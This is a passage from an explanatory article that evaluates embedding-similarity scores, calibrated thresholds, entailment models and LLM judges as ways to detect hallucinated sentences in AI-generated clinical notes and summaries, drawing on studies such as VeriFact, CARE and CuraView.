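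BN and colleagues then measured how strongly each detector's output correlated with the number of errors in a note. The figures are absolute values, so 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, whether positive or negative.

| Method | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Sentence similarity, BioBERT | 0.23 | 0.15 |
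| BERTScore | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| FENICE, an entailment check on extracted claims | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Language model counts unsupported facts in one step | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Extracted facts matched by all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Extracted facts matched by a language model | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Sentence similarity correlated only weakly with the number of natural errors. The correlation was 0.22, so the score accounts for about 5% of the variation. When BN and colleagues left out errors about age and sex, which they considered less serious, the correlation fell to 0.13. BioBERT, which was trained on biomedical text, did no better than the small general encoder.

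Detectors' results on planted errors were a poor guide to their results on natural ones. FENICE had the highest correlation on planted errors and one of the lowest on natural errors, so a developer who chose a detector by its results on planted errors would have picked one that hardly worked on real notes. One likely reason is that every planted error was a fact that the source no longer contained, while the natural errors also included misunderstandings, where the note misstates something the conversation covers.

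The embedding score's correlation on natural errors rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when a language model first split both the transcript and the note into single facts, so that the program compared facts with facts. A language model that did the matching itself reached 0.36, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Splitting the text probably helps by undoing the effect of condensation.

Both the note and the transcript had to be split into facts. When the program compared facts from the note with whole sentences from the transcript, the correlation was only 0.19 on natural errors and 0.08 on planted ones. Splitting also removes much of the efficiency advantage of embeddings, since a language model has to read the whole conversation.

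Even the best figures leave most of the variation unexplained, and a correlation with the number of errors doesn't show whether a detector flags the sentences that contain them. It could flag three sentences in a note with three errors and be wrong about all of them.

### Hospital summaries and copied text

An older study found a stronger relationship, but much of it may come from copying. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* covers 29 summaries of HIV patients' hospital stays. Six clinicians checked the conditions, drugs, procedures and plans in each of the 245 sentences against the patient's notes. The researchers then correlated the error rates with the scores of automatic metrics.

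BERTScore, comparing each sentence with the most relevant source text, had a correlation of 0.48 with the clinicians' error rates. The share of words that also appeared in the source had a correlation of 0.46, so BERTScore's embeddings added little beyond word overlap.

Copying was a good guide to whether a sentence was supported, partly because LED, the model that wrote the summaries, copied so much. About 95% of its words came from the notes, compared with 88% in summaries by clinicians. For the quarter of sentences with the least copying, the correlation for BARTScore, the best standard metric tested, fell from 0.54 to 0.30. Newer language models tend to rephrase more, so a metric that did well on these summaries from 2023 may do worse on current ones.

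The clinicians found errors in 18% of the items they checked, and the types of error differed in how well copying predicted them:

| Type of error | Share of all items | Correlation with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the notes | 4% | 0.39 |
| Incorrect details | 11% | 0.25 |
| Important details missing | 3% | 0.02 |

The metrics detected inventions most easily, but incorrect details were almost three times as common. The clinicians judged 57% of the incorrect details to be critical, meaning they could harm the patient's treatment. In one case, the model copied "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, although the patient was by then gravely ill.

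### BERTScore and a small LLM judge

A pilot study by Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, is more favourable to embeddings. Six small language models summarized the health records of 30 patients for radiologists, and experts rated the 180 summaries on six criteria, including relevance and hallucinations. BERTScore correlated with the relevance ratings at 0.61, compared with 0.59 for an LLM judge, Mistral-small-24b.

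With 180 summaries, a correlation of this size has a margin of error of roughly 0.1, so the two methods were practically tied. They were also tied on hallucinations, but with much lower correlations of 0.23 for BERTScore and 0.22 for the judge. A summary can be relevant and well organized and still contain a false statement, so a metric that tracks experts' opinions of relevance may be a poor measure of hallucinations. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that neither method detects them reliably.

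The judges in this study were much weaker than the best current models. Vasilev and colleagues chose small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, and they compressed the one they used for the main comparison. On one set of summaries, each of the two judges found only two of the nine hallucinations that the experts identified. A judge also missed that a summary gave a body temperature of 39.0 °C when the record gave 36.6 °C. In other cases, it detected an invented statement but deducted points for grammar instead.

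BERTScore also had the advantage of comparing each generated summary with one that clinicians had written from the same record. A check against the source wouldn't have that reference summary, and a hospital that already had one for every patient would have little need for generated summaries.

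## What does passing a threshold guarantee?

Passing a threshold of 0.85 guarantees only that at least one source sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.85 or more with the report sentence. The chance that a passing sentence is a hallucination depends on the encoder, the kind of text, how often the language model hallucinates, and how well the score separates supported sentences from unsupported ones.

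### What counts as a high score

In *Using Large Language Models to Translate Machine Results to Human Results*, Niraula and Stubblefield (2025) had GPT-3.5 write chest X-ray reports from the output of an image-recognition program. They compared each report with the radiologist's, using OpenAI's encoder text-embedding-ada-002. Every score fell between 0.804 and 0.934, and they took the mean of 0.88 as a sign of strong agreement. But they didn't measure the similarity between reports on different patients. Those might also score above 0.80 with this encoder, because they describe the same organs in much the same words.

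In one of Niraula and Stubblefield's examples, the generated report makes a serious error by putting fluid around the right lung when the radiologist found it around the left. They don't give the score for this pair, but if they included the pair in the comparison, its score was at least 0.804.

*Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma* (Bosbach, Heide and colleagues, 2026) did compare reports on different cases. It used nine German reports on each of three cases, six by language models and three by junior doctors. Average similarity was 0.60 to 0.73 for reports on the same case and 0.33 for reports on different cases. The lowest score for two reports on the same case was 0.443 and the highest for reports on different cases was 0.422, so a threshold of 0.43 would have sorted every pair correctly. A threshold of 0.85 would have rejected every pair of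 reports on one of the cases, where the highest score was 0.811.

A score of 0.81 was among the lowest in the X-ray study and among the highest in the melanoma study, partly because Bosbach and colleagues used TF-IDF word weights instead of sentence embeddings. Both studies compared finished reports with one another, not with their sources, but the same score can also mean different things when reports are checked against sources. A developer can reduce this problem by scoring some reports against the wrong patient's notes. If those mismatched pairs average 0.80, a score of 0.85 is only weak evidence that a report matches its source.

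### Round numbers and fitted thresholds

Many detectors come with a default threshold of 0.5. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this default on medical summaries with an LLM judge and two smaller checking models. The target was for no more than 15% of the summaries to contain an unflagged hallucination. In five of seven tests, the default missed this target, leaving unflagged hallucinations in 15.8% to 19.6% of the summaries. In another test, an entailment model met the target but flagged 58% of the sentences in radiology summaries. Bedi and colleagues left cosine similarity out of these tests because its scores aren't probabilities, so 0.5 has no natural meaning for it.

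The alternative is to choose the threshold from pairs of texts that people have labelled. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) did this for the US Food and Drug Administration, which often receives several reports of the same suspected side effect. Reviewers had sorted 2,297 reports into duplicates and non-duplicates. With the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, the median similarity was 0.87 for duplicate pairs and 0.48 for random pairs of other reports. A threshold of 0.72 found 96% of the duplicates and correctly rejected 94% of the other pairs.

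The check did worse when Janiczak and colleagues compared only reports from the same safety review, which usually concern the same drug and side effect. The median similarity between non-duplicates rose to 0.67. Even with a higher threshold of 0.76, the check wrongly matched 30% of non-duplicate pairs, up from 6%, while finding 92% of duplicates. A clinical source check is more like this harder test, because all the sentences in a patient's record are about the same patient.

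In *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used 200 labelled phrases from obstetric notes to search for more of the same kind. They reviewed the five closest matches to each phrase and then looked at how the results changed with the threshold:

| Lowest similarity accepted | Phrases found | Correct |
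|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 831 | 383 (46%) |
| 0.75 | 93 | 64 (69%) |
| 0.95 | 3 | 3 (100%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 increased the share of matches that were correct but lost 319 of the 383 correct phrases. At 0.75, 73% of matches were correct for respectful wording such as "patient states", but only three of nine were correct for language that could marginalize a patient. One of the wrong matches said only that the patient lived nearby and could visit her baby. Scroggins and colleagues didn't search the remaining text for phrases they had missed, so the 69% is the share of matches that were correct, and the share of all such phrases that the search found is unknown.

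Duplicate searches and source checks both test whether two texts are alike, which cosine similarity measures. Two reports of the same side effect are still duplicates if they differ in a detail, and many do. Janiczak and colleagues compared seven items, including age, sex, drugs and whether the outcome was serious, in 237 groups of duplicates. All seven matched in only 39 groups. A duplicate search should tolerate such differences, but in a source check, a different drug or outcome may be the error the clinician needs to find.

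### When hallucinations are rare

When hallucinations are rare, a threshold can catch most of them and still produce mostly false alarms. In the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) and judged that 84 of these could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Other systems could have quite different rates. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote these notes from transcripts of primary-care consultations, not from retrieved records, and the rate combines 18 experiments with different prompts and methods. One experiment, which first broke the transcript into facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

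Suppose a check catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of supported sentences, far better than similarity did on the trial reports. At a hallucination rate of 1.47%, 1,000 sentences contain 14.7 hallucinations and 985.3 supported sentences. The check flags about 13 of the hallucinations and 197 of the supported sentences, so only about one flag in 16 is correct. At the pace of the clinicians in the VeriFact study, reviewing the flags would take almost nine hours.

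About 1.5 hallucinations pass, along with 788 supported sentences. The risk that a passing sentence is a hallucination is therefore about 0.19%, or one in 540, compared with one in 68 before the check. In general, if p is the share of sentences that are hallucinations, c the share of hallucinations caught and f the share of supported sentences flagged, then

risk after passing = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

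If c and f are equal, the score doesn't separate the two kinds of sentence. The factors (1 − c) and (1 − f) cancel, and the risk after passing is still p. The next table applies the formula to 1,000 sentences with Asgari's rate. The middle row uses the estimate for similarity on the trial reports.

| Hallucinations caught | Supported sentences flagged | True flags | False flags | Hallucinations that pass | Risk after passing |
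|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 13.2 | 197 | 1.5 | 0.19% |
| 80% | 70% | 11.8 | 690 | 2.9 | 0.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 11.8 | 788 | 2.9 | 1.47% |

In the last row, clinicians would review 800 sentences, and the 200 that passed would be no safer than unchecked sentences. The check would still have caught 80% of the hallucinations, so a high catch rate alone is weak evidence that the score works.

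The risk that a passing sentence is hallucinated also depends on the language model that wrote the report. Using labels from GPT-5, Bedi and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 8.5% in model-written discharge summaries. If the check in the first row performed equally well on these summaries, a passing sentence would have a risk of 1.1%, not much below the 1.47% for an unchecked sentence in the consultation notes.

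Small risks per sentence add up over a whole report. The consultation notes averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. After the check in the first row, about 4% would still contain one, assuming clinicians corrected everything it caught.

### Setting a limit on misses

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed a general version that works with any score. A hospital could apply it to a similarity check like this:

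1. Clinicians label every sentence in n past reports as supported or hallucinated.
2. The hospital decides what counts as a failure, such as a report with at least one unflagged hallucination, and sets the highest acceptable failure rate, α.
3. A program tries a range of thresholds and counts the failures, m, at each one.
4. It chooses the lowest threshold at which (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α, since a lower threshold produces fewer flags.
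5. It uses that threshold on new reports.

With 99 labelled reports and a limit of 10%, (m + 1)/100 must be no more than 0.10, where m is the number of reports that fail, so up to nine may fail. With only eight reports, even a threshold with no failures gives 1/9, or 11%. No threshold then meets the limit, so the method falls back on its most cautious setting and flags every sentence.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the new report as a failure. Even so, at most ten of the 100 reports fail. If the new report comes from the same mix as the labelled ones (a condition called exchangeability), each of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new one fails is at most 10%. The method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the number of failures. A similarity check meets this requirement because raising the threshold can only add flags.

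### What the limit leaves out

Calibration limits misses but not false alarms. A program that flags every sentence has no misses, so it satisfies any limit on them. Random scores would also satisfy the limit if the program flagged enough sentences. When Sinha calibrated the same score on two sets of general text, the threshold was 0.474 for the swapped answers and 0.060 for HaluEval, where every correct answer also scored high enough to be flagged. Sinha calls the guarantee "operationally meaningless" in such cases.

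The limit also applies only on average, over both the new case and the random choice of calibration data (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A hospital that happened to label 99 unusually easy reports would get a threshold that misses too much. With 99 reports and a limit of 10%, the actual failure rate would typically vary by about three percentage points from one set of labelled reports to another.

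The guarantee limits the average rate across all reports, so the risk for a particular patient can be higher. Suppose 90% of a hospital's reports are routine and 10% concern long, complicated stays. If 5% of the routine reports and 55% of the complicated ones contain an unflagged hallucination, the overall rate is exactly 10%, which still meets the hospital's limit. To control the rate for complicated stays, the hospital would have to calibrate on them separately, which requires more labelled reports.

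The limit may no longer hold if the reports change. Bedi and colleagues calibrated their system on short discharge documents and tested it on long ones. Of the long documents, 17.5% had an unflagged hallucination, which exceeded their limit of 15%. The share was 12.7% when they split the documents randomly between calibration and testing. A new hospital, report template, language model or encoder could also invalidate the limit.

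Recalibration can restore the limit but may greatly increase the number of sentences to review. When Bedi and colleagues recalibrated for different language models, their system flagged 13.7% of the sentences in consultation notes by Llama 3.3 and 62.0% in notes by GPT-5. They suggest that the rate was higher for GPT-5 because the judge rated more of its sentences as only partly supported.

### Calibrating an LLM judge

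CARE, developed by Bedi and colleagues, calibrates the scores of an LLM judge. GPT-5-mini reads the source and rates each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The system flags a sentence if its average score is at or below the calibrated threshold. For calibration, the larger GPT-5 labels the sentences in a set of past summaries.

In one example, CARE flagged six of the 33 sentences in the summary of a consultation with a 58-year-old man with heart failure. The six included both sentences that GPT-5 had labelled unsupported. The other four were supported, including one about a plan to add the drug carvedilol, so a clinician would have to check six sentences to find two errors.

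Bedi and colleagues set the limit for summaries with an unflagged hallucination at 15% and tested CARE on five kinds of medical text. The average failure rate was between 5.7% and 12.8%. The thresholds ranged from 0.50 to 0.80, so no single threshold suited every kind of text, even with the same judge and rating scale.

They also calibrated cosine similarity in the same way, taking the highest similarity between each summary sentence and the source. It met the same limit, but it had to flag far more sentences to do so:

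| Type of summary | Sentences flagged, judge | Hallucinations caught, judge | Sentences flagged, cosine | Hallucinations caught, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | 13.7% | 87.5% | 86.0% | 89.6% |
| Hospital courses | 13.5% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Chest X-ray conclusions | 24.4% | 82.9% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| Discharge summaries | 22.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Research articles | 7.7% | 86.2% | 55.1% | 71.3% |

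On discharge summaries, cosine similarity flagged 94.9% of the sentences and caught 95.0% of the hallucinations. Flagging the same share of sentences at random would have worked about as well, and the few sentences that passed were about as likely to be hallucinations as any other. Based on the figures for the judge, a sentence that passed had about a 0.6% risk of being a hallucination, compared with 8.5% for sentences overall.

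The comparison is somewhat unfair to embeddings. Bedi and colleagues took theirs from the original BERT, which was not trained to place similar sentences close together, so a modern sentence encoder might meet the limit with fewer flags. The judge may also have benefited from being in the same model family as GPT-5, which supplied the labels. But a language model judge can still flag too many sentences. When the team used the small model Qwen3.5-4B as the judge on consultation notes and hospital courses, calibration met the limit by flagging every sentence.

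Two clinicians independently checked 46 of the summaries. They marked hallucinated sentences 83 times, covering 53 different sentences because they often marked the same one. CARE had flagged the sentence in 73 of the 83 cases (88%). It missed at least one hallucination in 11% of the summaries by one clinician's labels and 9% by the other's, both below the 15% limit.

However, 29 of the 46 summaries came from the calibration data, though the threshold depended on GPT-5's labels for them, not the clinicians'. The overall figures also combine types of text that had different results. Among the 15 consultation notes, CARE left a hallucination unflagged in three (20%) by one clinician's labels and four (27%) by the other's. This sample is too small to show that the limit fails for consultation notes, but the result is consistent with GPT-5 having recognized only about half of the hallucinations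 that the clinicians marked in those notes. Calibration limits only the errors that the labels identify.

Flagging a hallucination doesn't ensure that someone corrects it, either. In a small study with an earlier version of CARE, three clinicians reviewed and edited summaries in 75 sessions and saw CARE's flags in about half of them. In those sessions, they removed or rewrote 51% of the hallucinated sentences that CARE had flagged and 58% of those it had not.

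## What can the score be used for, and what has to check the claim itself?

Embedding similarity works better for finding relevant evidence than for checking whether a claim is true. A false statement can pass a similarity threshold because it is close to the sentence that contradicts it. This closeness is useful in a search, because the contradicting sentence is the one a checker needs to read. Several recent systems therefore use similarity only to find the relevant part of the record, then use a separate step with rules, an entailment model or an LLM judge to check whether that part supports the claim.

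### Matching by similarity and checking by rules

The fact-checker in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* separates the two steps completely. It breaks the summary and the patient's record into atomic claims with four parts: an entity such as a drug or test, an attribute, a value and a time. One of the paper's examples is a summary that gives a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL when the record has 2.1 for the same time. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, so this error could hide a kidney problem. The program handles it like this:

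1. It turns the statement in the summary into a claim with creatinine as the entity and 1.2 mg/dL as the value.
2. It computes the cosine between this claim and every claim in the record and keeps the closest, which should be the creatinine of 2.1.
3. It checks whether one claim is negated and the other is not. Neither is, so the pair passes.
4. It compares the times and looks for states that cannot occur together, such as being on a ventilator and breathing unaided. It finds no conflict.
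5. It compares the values. Since 1.2 is not 2.1, the claim fails and gets the label Not Supported.

The program has no threshold, so whether the cosine in step 2 is 0.95 or 0.60 doesn't affect the result. If the record contains nothing relevant, the program still picks the closest claim and relies on the rules to reject it. For example, it might match "patient treated with antibiotics" with "patient underwent imaging study" at a cosine of about 0.3.

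The developers tested the program on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries of intensive-care patients' records. It had a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.86. These figures measure how well it recognized supported claims, so they don't show how many hallucinations it caught. The paper's other figures make it possible to work that out:

| | Passed | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2,340 | 502 | 2,842 |
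| Unsupported claims | 288 | 656 | 944 |

The program caught 69% of the unsupported claims and missed 288. About 43% of its flags were false alarms. Its accuracy was 79%, but marking every claim as supported would have scored 75%. Clinicians had reviewed the extracted claims before the test, so a fully automatic version might do worse. The developers did not test cosine similarity on its own, so we can't tell from this test how much the rules added.

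The paper reports results with each check removed in turn, but they are hard to explain. A claim has to pass every check to count as supported, so removing one cannot reduce the number of claims that pass, and recall should stay the same or rise. Reported recall instead fell every time, for example from 0.82 to 0.66 without the number check.

Rules catch only the conflicts that someone has written a rule for. The developers expect the program to be less reliable for rare cancers, transplant patients and drug interactions. The four-part format also has no place for a cause, so it could miss the error about the man with cholangitis, whose report gave the wrong reason for his breathing tube. Another rule requires any summary that mentions pneumonia to also mention antibiotics. A summary that correctly reports pneumonia but leaves out the treatment would fail, even though this is an omission,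 not a hallucination.

The similarity search can also pick the wrong claim. A hospital record may contain a creatinine result for every day of the stay, and encoders barely distinguish one number from another. If the program compares a report's discharge value with the admission value in the record, the rules may reject a true statement. Passing several close matches to the rules would reduce this risk.

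### Entailment models

An entailment model takes the source text and the claim as input and estimates the probabilities that the source entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It is trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled with the same three categories. Claims that the source contradicts, and claims that it neither entails nor contradicts, correspond to the two kinds of hallucination.

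Unlike cosine similarity, entailment depends on the order of the texts, so an entailment model can distinguish a report that omits a detail from one that adds a detail. It also processes both texts together, so it can relate a "no" in one to the matching finding in the other, whereas a sentence encoder compresses each text separately.

Similarity can make entailment checking much faster by limiting which passages are compared with each report sentence. In the earlier example of 40 report sentences and 125 passages, first searching for the five closest passages to each sentence would cut the entailment model's time from about 21 minutes to under one. But the model can't use a passage that the search left out.

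Entailment models still make many mistakes on medical text. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs* reports that a model Košprdić and colleagues trained on health claims classified only half of the claims correctly, and that GPT-4 models did better. FENICE, the entailment method in BN and colleagues' test, hardly worked on natural errors. This is partly because supporting a clinical statement may require medical knowledge or several passages, while many entailment models were trained on pairs of short general sentences.

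### Language models as judges

VeriFact, the system that checked the report on the man with cholangitis, leaves the decision to an LLM judge. Chung and colleagues designed it to imitate a clinician looking through a patient's chart:

1. A language model splits the report into atomic claims and the patient's notes into facts.
2. For each claim, the program searches the facts by embedding similarity and by shared words, then merges the results.
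3. A reranker, a slower model that reads the claim and a fact together, sorts the results, and the program keeps up to 50 facts.
4. The judge reads the claim and these facts, chooses Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and explains its choice.

Searching by words as well as embeddings helps find drug names and abbreviations that the encoder may not have learned. The judge then detected that the stated reason for the man's breathing tube was wrong, an error that a similarity threshold could easily have missed.

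Chung and colleagues report agreement of up to 92.7% between VeriFact and the clinicians' final labels, compared with 88.5% between individual clinicians. But the first figure is for whole sentences and the second is for atomic claims. These are the matching figures for reports written by a language model:

| Unit checked | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact's best agreement with the final labels |
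|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Even within a row, the comparison favours VeriFact. The final labels are the majority view of three clinicians, with further review when all three disagreed, so they contain fewer individual mistakes. Two clinicians who disagree may differ because either one is wrong. Suppose there are only two possible labels, and each clinician independently chooses the right one with probability p. They then agree with each other with probability

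p² + (1 − p)²

For this to equal 88.5%, p must be about 94%, higher than VeriFact's 88.8% on atomic claims. For sentences, p is about 92%, close to VeriFact's 92.7%. By this rough estimate, VeriFact matched a typical clinician on sentences but not on atomic claims, so the test doesn't establish that VeriFact "exceeds the average clinician's ability", as the paper suggests.

Most of the statements were also supported, which makes high agreement easier to reach. When at least one of the three clinicians marked a claim in a model-written report as Not Supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 34% of the time.

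Splitting text into claims can introduce errors too. One report listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The language model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot detect.

### Graphs and attention

Some newer systems rely less on similarity to find evidence. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) turns each patient's record into a graph, a network that links the patient to diagnoses, drugs, test results and procedures. A link can record that a doctor prescribed a drug or that the drug is unsafe with a certain condition, so the program can connect a prescription with an allergy recorded elsewhere.

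CuraView still uses embeddings to find starting points in the graph. For each report sentence, it finds the 20 nearest items by vector similarity and adds the items directly linked to them. A language model then grades the sentence as explicitly supported, indirectly supported, unsupported or contradicted.

Ye and colleagues tested CuraView on 1,103 sentences from the hospital courses of 50 patients. A language model had rewritten some of the sentences to include errors. CuraView detected 90.9% of the contradictions with a precision of 76.5%, for an F1 of 0.83. They compared it with two other LLM-judge methods but not with cosine similarity, and they consider similarity metrics a poor measure for this task.

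They credit the graph with much of the improvement over the other methods. Their results for unsupported and contradicted sentences together suggest that the judge mattered more:

| Evidence and judge | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages, Qwen3-Plus | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Graph, Qwen3-Plus | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Graph, Qwen3-14B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Graph, Qwen3-14B trained on similar errors | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

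Replacing passages with a graph raised F1 by only 0.02 when the judge stayed the same, and changing the judge raised it by another 0.12. The final version was also trained on errors produced by the same process as the test errors, so it may do worse on errors that occur naturally.

CuraView's results also varied by type of error. F1 was 0.59 for medication errors but only 0.15 for negation and 0.11 for invented facts. These low scores probably reflect, in part, errors that CuraView detected but put in the wrong category. Still, invented facts may be the most common type of error in practice. When Ye and colleagues ran CuraView on 25 reports generated by the medical model Meditron-7B, it put 38 of its 45 flags in that category, though no clinician checked whether those flags were correct.

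Another way to find the source of a summary sentence is to use attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes. *Cite-While-You-Generate* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this with the model Qwen2.5-VL. For each token the model writes, the program averages the attention weights and finds the three input tokens with the highest averages. The source sentence that contains most of these three tokens gets one vote. The program then cites every source sentence that gets votes from at least 16% of the tokens in the summary sentence, so a source needs four votes to be cited for a 25-token sentence.

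Yan and colleagues compared attention with embedding similarity on 256 doctor–patient conversations and radiology reports, using an LLM judge's choice of sources as the correct answer. With Qwen2.5-VL, attention had an F1 of 76% and similarity 72%. With LLaVA-NeXT, similarity scored slightly higher, at 64% to attention's 62%. Attention found the exact set of sources more often with both models, but similarity was a reasonable way to find at least some of them.

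*From Attribution to Abstention*, a later version of the work, shows that a summary sentence can be linked to the correct source without being fully supported by it. With the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision, the program linked 2,477 summary sentences to the correct sources, but the judge found only 63% of these sentences fully supported. A model's attention can be on the right source sentence while the text it generates misstates that sentence. Attention tracing also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial services rarely provide.

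### Objections to LLM judges

Cost is becoming a weaker objection to checking the claims themselves. Ye and colleagues estimate that CuraView costs about 3.9 cents per patient through a commercial service, so checking 1,000 patients a day would cost about $39 a day. Similarity is still far cheaper for a developer rescoring thousands of reports after every software change.

Privacy depends on where the judge runs. Hospitals may not accept sending notes to an outside company, but a judge can also run locally. VeriFact ran on one machine with four graphics processors, and CuraView's 14-billion-parameter judge ran on a single consumer graphics card. A small encoder needs much less hardware, and some hospitals may only have enough to run one.

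A more serious problem is that judges can disagree about the same evidence. The precision and recall in the CuraView table imply that Qwen3-Plus flagged about 65% more sentences than the untrained Qwen3-14B, even though both used the graph. Hallucination rates measured by different judges therefore can't be compared directly. It also isn't always possible to make one judge fully repeatable. Chung and colleagues kept a little randomness in VeriFact's judge because the model sometimes got stuck repeating nonsense at lower randomness settings.

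A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the report. VeriFact used Llama 3.1 to write the reports, split them into claims and judge the claims. If Llama gets an abbreviation wrong when writing, it may get it wrong again when checking. Using a different model as the judge would reduce this risk.

Finally, a judge can only use the evidence it receives. Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact with 5, 10, 25 and 50 facts per claim, and the number of facts affected agreement with clinicians more than any other setting. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most their hardware allowed. CuraView wrongly flagged a statement that a patient had received intravenous fluids, because the treatment had no separate entry in the procedure records. Better retrieval would help a judge in such cases, so embeddings are worth improving even if they are never used to decide whether a claim is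 true.

### Where similarity is useful

Similarity is most useful for retrieval, where a mistake can still be caught. A search can return 50 facts, 49 of them irrelevant, as long as the judge or clinician sees the relevant one. Encoders retrained on negation, side and severity could rank the results better even if their scores gave no reliable threshold.

Software can also use the score to link each report sentence to its likely sources, so a clinician can click on a sentence and read the original note. It should present these links as places to look and not as proof, since the top-ranked source may contradict the report. Showing several links would help with sentences that combine facts from different notes.

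The score can also help decide what a reviewer reads first. Yan and colleagues tested such a ranking on summaries by two models, using an LLM judge's labels as the standard. The highest cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.70 for Qwen3-8B's summaries and 0.76 for HuatuoGPT-Vision's, compared with about 0.59 in the test on trial reports. Attention had AUCs of 0.59 and 0.77, so similarity was clearly better for Qwen3-8B and practically tied with attention for HuatuoGPT-Vision.

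All twenty of HuatuoGPT-Vision's lowest-similarity sentences were at least partly unsupported, compared with ten of the twenty for Qwen3-8B. About 38% of each model's sentences were unsupported overall, so ranking by similarity was very helpful for HuatuoGPT-Vision but only slightly better than random for Qwen3-8B. These results still don't justify accepting every sentence above a set similarity score. If the scores are normally distributed, a cutoff that catches 80% of the unsupported sentences would also flag about 43% of the supported ones for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

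A review queue should not depend on similarity alone. Reviewers could first check statements about allergies, drugs, doses and the side of the body, whatever their scores, because similarity often misses errors in them. They could then check the remaining sentences in order of similarity.

The score can also detect text that has little to do with its source. Sinha's swapped answers were easy to detect for this reason, and a report filed under the wrong patient might be too. A sudden fall in the average score after a software update would be a reason to investigate, provided the encoder and the kind of report had not changed. A steady average would not show that the update was safe, because the new version could get more doses wrong without changing the score much.

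### What a paper should report

A similarity score means little without something to compare it with. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026), for example, a small language model trained on 487 cases turned structured findings from brain scans into short written conclusions. It reached a BERTScore of 0.9513 on 141 test cases. This score measures similarity to a reference conclusion rather than to the source, but both kinds of score need a point of comparison.

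To "argue against our own number", Alshamlan compares the result with the 0.8054 that Voinea and colleagues reported for a larger model trained on 21,152 real hospital reports. The smaller model was unlikely to be better. Its score was probably high because its inputs and the reference conclusions came from the same annotations and followed a template, so almost any output in the right format would score highly. Alshamlan drew no conclusion about quality from the score because neither the model before training nor a simple template had been tested. The model also sometimes gave tumour sizes in millimetres or centimetres when its input had only pixels. Nobody counted how often this happened, and the high BERTScore did not reveal it.

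Another experiment in the paper shows how a comparator can change the meaning of a result. A program that graded brain tumours was right 74% of the time, but answering "high-grade" every time would have been right 79% of the time.

The paper's main experiment shows why it matters how a threshold was chosen. A program that identified tumour types withheld its answer when its confidence fell below one threshold or its uncertainty rose above another. It withheld 18 of 1,000 answers, and 12 of those were wrong. Alshamlan had chosen the thresholds by trial and had no record of which images were used, so they may have been the test images. If they were, the result probably looks better than it would on new images. The scores for individual images were also lost, so nobody can work out how other thresholds would have performed.

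A paper that reports embedding similarity for clinical reports should therefore include:

- the encoder, its version and its input limit;
- the unit of comparison, such as sentences or whole reports, and whether the other text is the source or a reference;
- the threshold, how the researchers chose it and which data they used;
- the score of at least one comparator, such as a simple template, another patient's notes or the same report with planted errors;
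- the miss and false alarm rates on a sample of reports that clinicians have labelled.

Planting errors is an easy first test. A developer can change the dose or swap left and right in 100 correct sentences, then rescore them. If the scores hardly change, the check can't detect those errors. If they do change, the developer still needs to test the check on natural errors, because results on planted ones can be misleading.

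Labelling the sample takes the most work, especially when hallucinations are rare. At the 1.47% rate that Asgari and colleagues found, 100 sentences would contain only one or two hallucinations, far too few to estimate a miss rate. Finding 50 would require labelling about 3,400 sentences, which would take about 140 hours at the VeriFact clinicians' pace. At the 8.5% rate that Bedi and colleagues found in discharge summaries, it would require about 590 sentences and 25 hours. Labelling only the low-scoring sentences would be quicker, but it would leave out the hallucinations that the score misses.
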